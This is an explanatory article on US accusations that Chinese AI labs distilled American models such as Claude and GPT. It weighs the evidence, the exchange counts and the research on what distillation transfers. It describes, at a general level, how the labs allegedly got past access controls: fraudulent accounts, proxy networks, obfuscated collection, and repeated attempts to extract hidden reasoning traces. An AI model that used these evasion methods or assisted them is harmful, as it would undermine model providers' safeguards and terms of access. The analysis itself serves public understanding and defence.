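# How much Chinese AI labs are said to have trained on the outputs of US models

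## What is distillation, and what did OpenAI accuse DeepSeek of?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. But since January 2025, US companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok without permission. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models had just rivalled some of the best American ones and shaken stock markets, was the first to be publicly accused. The dispute affects how people judge the AI race between the two countries. If Chinese models gained much of their ability from American ones, then a Chinese model that scores close to an American one is weaker evidence that China could have reached that level alone.

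### How a response becomes a training example

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first and largest stage, from trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Later, in supervised fine-tuning, its developers train it on example requests paired with the responses it should give. They can pay people to write those responses, or they can send the requests to a stronger model, called the teacher, and save its responses. Each request and its response make up an exchange, which can be used as a fine-tuning example without further work. Training on these exchanges adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model being trained (the student), so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's response to the same request.

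Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models by distillation, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out. (Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

A developer can use a teacher model in several ways, and the accusations against Chinese companies mix them together. The simplest is to copy its answers. This works well for tone, format and short factual replies, but badly for hard mathematics problems, because the final number doesn't show how to reach it. For those, the developer wants the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. A student model trained on traces can learn the method as well as the result. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models at the Allen Institute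 for AI, sees this as the main value of distillation. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that the data would be very hard to train on without the traces.

The other uses belong to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. The teacher can grade those attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a strong model is useful for judging whether a large program still has all its features after a rewrite in another language, but isn't needed to check that 1 + 2 = 3. The teacher can also write the tasks: problems, scenarios, and tests for checking solutions. Lambert thinks that finding good tasks is now often the hardest part of the work. CNAS adds that the teacher can remove errors and duplicates from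 data the developer already has.

A lab can do all of this with its own models. DeepSeek says that in training R1, it used reasoning traces from an earlier DeepSeek model, tests written by a second DeepSeek model and grading by a third.

### What an outsider misses

The original technique needs more than text. Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, introduced "knowledge distillation" in 2015 for image and speech recognition. For a language model it would work as follows. At each position in a text, the teacher has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match the whole list. In symbols, training minimises

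−Σ p_T(v) · log p_S(v)

where the sum runs over every token v, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. A customer who sees only the text knows a single token w, the one the teacher happened to produce, and can minimise only

−log p_S(w).

Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60%, a second 30% and a third 10%. The teacher's owner can read all three numbers directly, while a customer sees only one word and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate them. Averaged over enough repetitions, the two formulas give the same result, so text alone is still useful, but it is a slow and expensive way to get the same information. This is why *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats today's "distillation" as a loose name for synthetic data.

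Companies also hide the most useful text. OpenAI concealed the reasoning traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and Google showed Gemini's at first but later hid them. It is unclear how much protection this gives. Nolan (2025) suggested in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that o1's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival. Lambert, who does this kind of training for a living, is much more doubtful.

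Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can do. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert explains that producing them takes most of the computing power. An outside teacher can grade those attempts but cannot produce them. Unlike an outsider, a company distilling its own model also has the weights, and sometimes a stronger internal model that it doesn't sell. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, but lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training.

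### When is it unauthorised?

The technique is the same whether or not the teacher model's owner agrees to it. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and academics distil commercial models in their research with little objection, as long as they are not building a competitor. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the owner's terms of service or access rules.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "illicit" because it breaches terms, violates regional restrictions that bar use from China, and relies on fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites similar grounds, but its definition of "adversarial distillation" also requires that the work benefit a foreign adversary. An American start-up that used a false name to train a competing model on the same outputs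 would break the same contract but fall outside CNAS's definition.

So the line is mostly contractual, and courts have done little to test it. Toner calls the conduct a contractual violation. On trade secrets, she says only that recreating a competitor's training data "could potentially" count as acquiring them by improper means. Enforcement has also been selective. The ban on competitive use is several years old, and American academics and open-model builders used to worry about it a good deal. Lambert says the worry faded in 2024, and that no company had taken action against any of the smaller builders. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that would go beyond contracts by directing the government to identify and punish unauthorised extraction by "entities of concern".

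### The accusation of January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Rumours of distillation followed V3's release and grew after R1's. On 29 January the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen evidence of distillation. OpenAI was more cautious in its statement to other outlets. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quotes the company as saying it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

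The most concrete claim came from a Bloomberg report, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025). In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people downloading large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. The researchers believed these people "may be linked to DeepSeek". Microsoft told OpenAI, which then cut off their access.

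That suspicion is about who held some accounts, and it does not yet establish what went into R1. The downloads could have gone into V3, R1, small experiments, or nothing that DeepSeek released. OpenAI's reasoning models were also very new at the time, and o1 was available only as a preview until December.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, went further, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence, and Semafor reported the same day that he had called intellectual property theft "possible". OpenAI declined to give Fortune details of its own evidence. It did not publish that evidence or say how many accounts, exchanges or tokens were involved. Nolan fairly pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data, but that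 does not explain why OpenAI withheld its own records of what it had served to the suspect accounts.

By April, OpenAI was making its claim more firmly. The House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on DeepSeek that drew on a letter from OpenAI. In the letter, an unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around the safeguards on OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek had used its models to grade responses and filter data, according to Gizmodo. Industry leaders who met the committee gave the closest thing to a figure, saying that DeepSeek employees had used aliases to buy "dozens" of accounts for leading US models, not only OpenAI's.

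### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), its researchers told the referees during peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek-AI says it pre-trained the base model, V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. The company denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the final phase of pre-training. It does not estimate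 how much OpenAI-generated text the training data contained.

This passage is about the base model. For the fine-tuning stage, the supplement describes about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek generated roughly 600,000 reasoning examples with its own partly trained model and filtered them for correct answers. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions and the like. Some of these come from V3's earlier fine-tuning data, whose origin DeepSeek does not explain there. That earlier data would be one reasonable place to look for deliberately collected GPT answers. Outsiders can't check the accusation, and they can't check the denial either because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

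Accidental contamination is quite different in practice from what OpenAI alleged. A developer that deliberately queries a teacher model chooses the questions, so it can target a particular skill and collect as many examples as it can pay for. A web crawl picks up whatever people posted, scattered through trillions of tokens of other material, and will contain few reasoning traces that OpenAI never showed to its users. Crawling a public page also doesn't require an account, so it involves no false identity and breaks no agreement with OpenAI. Nearly every developer that trains on recent web text has some of this contamination in its data.

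AI-written solutions on the web could still have helped R1. Reinforcement learning makes good answers more probable, but it only works if the base model already produces them now and then. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the right answer is already among a model's top 15 or so guesses, training can move it to first place. V3-Base's guesses were good, and the AI-written solutions may be part of the reason. DeepSeek's denial can therefore be true even if R1 benefited from the output of OpenAI's models.

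The same contamination could explain why V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which many people took as proof of distillation. A model trained on a great many ChatGPT conversations pasted onto the web will call itself ChatGPT when asked which model it is, unless later training changes that answer. Lambert, however, thinks Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers fine-tuned them on Claude's outputs, including its reasoning. That explanation is more plausible for Claude than for ChatGPT, since the web presumably holds far fewer Claude conversations. Even where he is right, the reply doesn't show how many exchanges the developer used or who collected them.

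### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI raised the issue again in a memo to the same House committee on 12 February 2026, when DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

In the memo, OpenAI was more specific about who was involved than in January 2025, when it had been reviewing indications. It wrote that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including through proxy services, intermediaries that resell access to a model and hide who is using it. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did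 not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International.

According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI also extended the accusation to other Chinese model providers and to university laboratories, whose use of its models it thought would be "highly beneficial" to anyone building a competitor. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI wrote that over the previous year Chinese actors had "moved beyond" extracting reasoning traces to more elaborate, multi-stage processes. If so, hiding the traces now protects OpenAI's models less than it used to.

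OpenAI's claims are specific, and it is in a position to know who uses its service. But it competes with DeepSeek and was writing to a committee that already regarded DeepSeek as a security threat, and outsiders have only its word that the accounts were linked to the employees. Some outsiders have still made the accusation without qualification. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the committee that April, said DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". In September 2026, three US agencies dated the Chinese campaigns to at least late 2024 and listed GPT among the targets, MeriTalk reported. This gives some support to the timing and fits the Microsoft finding, but it is not independent confirmation if the agencies relied on the companies' own reports.

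OpenAI does not seem to have given the committee any numbers. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a sympathetic summary from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports none. When CNAS set out the volumes that American companies had disclosed, it had counts from Anthropic and Google but none from OpenAI. Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges, which it attributed to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies.

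## How many exchanges are Chinese labs said to have collected, and how good is the evidence?

The other two companies were MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total.

Anthropic has since given two more sets of figures, both much larger. In a letter of 10 June 2026 to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne carries the Reuters report as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In a report on the misuse of Claude, released on 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs. It gave counts for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai outside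 China) and the phone maker Xiaomi, but none for MiniMax or SenseTime.

| Lab | Period (2026) | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | not given | – | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds | – | Anthropic, February |
| DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | not given | – | Anthropic, February |
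| *All three* | not given | over 16 million | about 24,000 | – | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 0.64 million | AsiaOne, June |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one pool, second pool not given | 1.64 million | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network | 0.25 million | Anthropic, September |
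| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given | 0.86 million | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | 0.20 million | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 0.02 million | Anthropic, September |

### Why the figures can't simply be added

Adding up every lab's row gives about 235 million exchanges, but that counts some of Alibaba's traffic twice. The June letter covers 45 days, and 36 of them (1 May to 5 June) fall inside the period of the September count. If Alibaba's traffic in the letter ran at a steady 0.64 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic counted the same way both times, then about 23 million of the letter's 28.8 million exchanges are already in the September count of 151 million, and only the 6 million or so from late April are new. Alibaba's total from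 22 April to the end of July would then be about 157 million rather than 180 million.

On the same assumptions, Alibaba would have sent the other 128 million exchanges in the 56 days after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a daily peak of nearly 3 million. But Anthropic may also have rechecked May's traffic after writing the letter and attributed more of it to Alibaba. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did, so the rise from 0.64 to 1.64 million a day could be due to growth in Alibaba's use of Claude, better detection, or both.

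An older total of 44.8 million, which is still cited, adds February's rounded 16 million to the letter's 28.8 million. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, still used it in October, a month after Anthropic had published the larger counts. SCSP notes that the figures for the individual firms sum to 45.35 million, a difference due only to rounding. The older total doesn't double-count anything, but it leaves out most of what Anthropic has since reported.

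The totals are also a poor way to rank the labs because they cover such different periods. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges over three months are nearly twice DeepSeek's 12.1 million over two weeks, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many per day. At that rate, DeepSeek would have reached about 80 million from May to July, though Anthropic does not claim that it kept up that rate.

The number of accounts is an even worse measure. The figures in the June letter average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which one busy person could produce. At Alibaba's peak, some 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or about 850 each. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 270 exchanges over 20 days. Either the operators learned to send far more exchanges through each account, or Anthropic counted accounts differently in the two documents.

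### What the counts include and what they miss

Not every exchange was necessarily a training example, since some were used to answer customers' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, which would be about 12% of its average traffic over ten days. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools, but Anthropic doesn't say how often.

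Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help with their training infrastructure and with research on model architecture, and Anthropic does not say whether it left that work out of the 151 million. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says that most of them were used to clean up outputs Zhipu had already collected. If a lab gets a reasoning trace with one request and then cleans it up with three more, it has made four exchanges but has only one training example.

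Coding agents raise the count further. An agent usually sends a new request after each step, such as reading a file or running a test, so completing one task can take dozens of exchanges. The totals may also include failed attempts. One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority.

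Some of the traffic may have come from someone else. Proxy services have many customers, and Anthropic wrote in February that one such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. In September it reported that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the exchanges between the labs.

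The counts are also incomplete, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it notices and can tie to a lab. For DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, it reports on less than three weeks each. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations would have looked like ordinary customer use, so Anthropic would not have attributed them to SenseTime. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to run its own proxy service, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect the customers' exchanges, but gives no count for these either.

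All of these figures cover only Claude. In one case, Anthropic says Zhipu took its cybersecurity data mainly from another US company's top model and used Claude to grade the answers. Alibaba could therefore have more or less American-made training data than the 151 million exchanges.

### How Anthropic identified the labs

In February, Anthropic gave fairly specific evidence about who was behind the accounts. It cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within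 24 hours of the model's release. This is weaker evidence than the links to specific people, because many legitimate customers also switch quickly to new models.

It is harder to establish that a lab trained on the responses. Anthropic has an advantage over most accusers because it can read the requests. It says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and anyone reading those requests would have a good idea of their purpose. Anthropic also varies its confidence sensibly. It attributes the campaigns to specific labs "with high confidence", but says only that Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial of a new model in order to collect developers' sessions and replay them through Claude.

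Anthropic hasn't released anything that would let an outsider repeat the count, such as logs, account lists or a sample of exchanges with an explanation of how it classified them. In the same September report, it lists web domains and a network address for an unrelated fake-dating operation, but gives nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. It may have good reasons, including its customers' privacy and a wish not to teach the labs how it caught them. But SCSP is right to label the numbers "provider-reported allegations".

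Anthropic also benefits if people believe its claims. It competes with these labs, it lobbies for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and it sent the June letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI. Fortune (2026) noted that in September 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it has no bearing on whether the company can count requests accurately.

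The numbers are also embarrassing for Anthropic, since they mean that a company in a country where it refuses to sell Claude got nearly 3 million responses from the model in a day. Anthropic's interests are more likely to have affected how it labelled the exchanges than how it counted them. Calling the 151 million "exchanges from accounts that we link to Alibaba" would be more cautious than calling them "distillation attacks", but it would get less attention in the Senate.

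### What Google and the US government add

Google reported a much smaller figure than Anthropic. In February 2026, its threat-intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that blamed Chinese firms that month. But Google's report referred more broadly to private companies and researchers around the world, and did not name a Chinese lab. The report supports the claim that people try to distill models other than Claude, but it does not confirm Anthropic's counts.

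On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memo came a month before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It made the companies' accusation a government position, but that alone is not further evidence for it.

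Kratsios made a more specific claim in July. Six days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, he wrote in a post that PC Watch reproduced that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. (Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available model.) He did not say where the information came from.

The most detailed official accusation followed on 8 September, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that the agencies judged the Chinese government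 "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

The agencies probably drew on more than Anthropic's account. Their list includes StepFun, which Anthropic's does not, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic names. They also list particular GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which Anthropic would have had little way to track. They repeat that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable to train K3, but two days later Anthropic described campaigns against its Opus models and mentioned Fable as a target only for Zhipu, which it says gave up. Perhaps the government knew something that Anthropic chose not to publish, but the agencies do not separate their own intelligence from what US companies told them.

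It also contains mistakes. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. The agencies may have had in mind the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late for "mid-2025". Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which is odd in a list of thefts because OpenAI gives away the model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't show that the main accusation is wrong, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, and the lists are a poor basis for claims about which model learned from which.

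### Evidence from Chinese documents

Reuters instead examined what Chinese developers had written themselves. It reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

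These papers are the best independent evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, because they don't depend on claims by a US company or agency. But the conduct they describe is much milder than what has been alleged. The researchers published what they did, and the one dataset with a stated size is about 1/14,000 the size of Anthropic's count for Alibaba. The papers make it harder to deny that Chinese labs do this at all, but they can't confirm the allegations of fraudulent accounts, rerouted customers or hundreds of millions of exchanges.

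### The replies from China

The Chinese government has come close to claiming this. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* identifies a 27 July statement by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) as the first direct government response to the accusation about Kimi K3. The ministry said that the American accusations "lack factual basis" and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It argued that Chinese models come out very soon after the leading American ones, and that some are ahead in certain skills.

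The point about timing is somewhat persuasive for K3. Anthropic had to disable Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so Moonshot can't have had continuous access in the five weeks before K3's release. But fine-tuning comes late in a model's development and can be quick, so a short gap between the two releases doesn't rule out training on Fable's outputs.

The ministry replied to the three agencies on 9 September, and Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) has the full text. It again said the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had no factual or legal basis, called distillation a normal and neutral technique, and criticised American companies for imposing "broad geographic restrictions" on their users. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, but did not address the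 accounts. The complaint about double standards is fair as far as the technique goes. However, many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for others to use, so an American company doesn't need a false name to get them and train on them.

Other Chinese critics have mostly questioned the accusers' motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng calling the claims against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months after the article. Fudan University's AI governance centre read the White House memo as a sign of American unease about China's open-source models. Both could be right about the motives even if the counts are accurate.

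The companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, nor had it answered the Global Times, which was likely to be sympathetic. None of the six firms in the agencies' advisory replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek has given a detailed account of how it trained R1, but that account predates all of Anthropic's accusations and addresses OpenAI's models. The companies' silence is not an admission, since a company facing possible sanctions has reasons to let its government respond.

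Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that when Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

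## How much capability can that much data transfer?

Anthropic reports the number of exchanges but not their length, so the amount of training data has to be estimated. A short coding answer with its reasoning is roughly 2,000 tokens, and a long solution to a hard mathematics problem is roughly 10,000. If each of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba fell within that range, the total would be 0.3 to 1.5 trillion tokens.

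For pre-training, that isn't very much. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3, its main 2025 family of models. The exchanges would come to 2% to 10% of V3's data, or 1% to 4% of Qwen3's. For fine-tuning, though, that is a very large amount. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples it also used for R1. Alibaba's count is nearly 190 times that. Interconnects compares the data with the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, which had 20 billion tokens, a fifteenth of the lower estimate for Alibaba.

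### How much of it is usable?

Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in its analysis of Anthropic's February figures. At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Exchanges that long are plausible for coding agents, but multiplying exchanges by their length is also most misleading for agents, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose a task takes 30 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and the last 30,000. The total is 465,000 tokens, or 15,500 per exchange, which is well inside the Interconnects range. But the finished transcript is only 30,000 tokens long, and a developer might keep it as a single training example.

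Many of the exchanges were never meant as training examples, and a careful developer removes wrong answers, failed attempts and near-duplicates from the rest. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how much remained, so the shares in this table are only illustrative.

| Share of exchanges that become examples | Examples | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.5 trillion |
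| 1 in 10 | 15 million | 30 billion | 151 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 million | 3 billion | 15 billion |

Even if Alibaba threw away 99 exchanges in 100, it would have almost twice as many examples as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's countermeasures reduce the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. If Alibaba kept trying at the same rate, it would still get an amount somewhere between the last two rows, which is plenty for fine-tuning. So the amount of data probably isn't what limits the largest campaigns. The content of the examples and the ability of the student model matter more.

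### What a student can learn from a teacher's text

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged many of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the examples covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. The researchers concluded that closing the gap would take either a better base model or an "unwieldy" amount of imitation data.

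Chinese labs may now have both. The lower estimate for Alibaba is about 2,000 times the largest dataset in that paper, and today's base models are far stronger. Very little data can also be enough if the student model is strong. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it think for longer.

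They also trained on all 59,000 examples, and the score was 53%, one more problem solved with 59 times the data. With 1,000 examples chosen at random, it was only 37%. A 30-problem test is a noisy measure, but the pattern makes sense if Qwen already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed and the traces mainly trained it to work through a problem at length. A model can learn that habit from a few good examples, after which thousands more add little. A few examples wouldn't be enough to teach facts or skills that the base model lacks.

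DeepSeek's R1 paper has the most direct comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained two copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems and scored 47% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, and it scored 73%. The fine-tuned copy also scored higher on a graduate-level science test (62% against 55%) and a coding test (57% against 40%).

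That large advantage is the best published evidence that a good teacher can improve a model more than a developer's own reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek had already paid for the reinforcement learning behind the teacher, R1, which scored 80%. The students were also much smaller than the models that Chinese labs are accused of improving with Claude. DeepSeek raised the AIME score of its large V3-Base model from about 16% to above 70% using reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning examples. A lab with a base model of that quality has less need for a teacher, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check.

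### Experiments on coding agents

American models are now more useful for teaching other skills than competition mathematics. The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly aimed at coding, tool use and long tasks. To study this kind of work, Anthropic compared student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces with student models trained on summaries of those traces, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The models trained on full traces scored 80.4% and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

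The difference between these two scores measures how much more the student gained from full traces than from summaries. The total gain from distillation can't be calculated from the 80.4% score alone, because it depends on the student's score before training, and 许 gives neither that score nor the student's name. If the student started at 70%, the full traces added about 10 points and the summaries less than 2, so hiding the traces would remove most of the benefit. If it started at 30%, the full traces added about 50 points and the summaries about 42, so hiding the traces would remove little of the benefit.

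The teacher, Opus 4.8, scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. The student trained on full traces was about 8 points behind its teacher, and the student trained on summaries was about 17 behind. But OpenAI, which created the benchmark, recently stopped using it because of what StationLM, in a summary of a Latent Space podcast episode, calls "fundamental problems".

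OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, made a similar comparison for coding and defensive security work. Students given exact traces did better than students given summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), which doesn't give scores. Both companies were explaining why they hide their models' traces, so they had reason to want this result, though that doesn't make it wrong. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) agree with Anthropic that distillation can cheaply replicate leading performance. But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they found that students trained on easily available data gained as much from further reinforcement learning as students trained on full traces. The amount of reinforcement learning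 may explain the difference from OpenAI's result. If so, a rough imitation of the teacher's reasoning is enough to get a student started, and the student can learn the rest from its own attempts.

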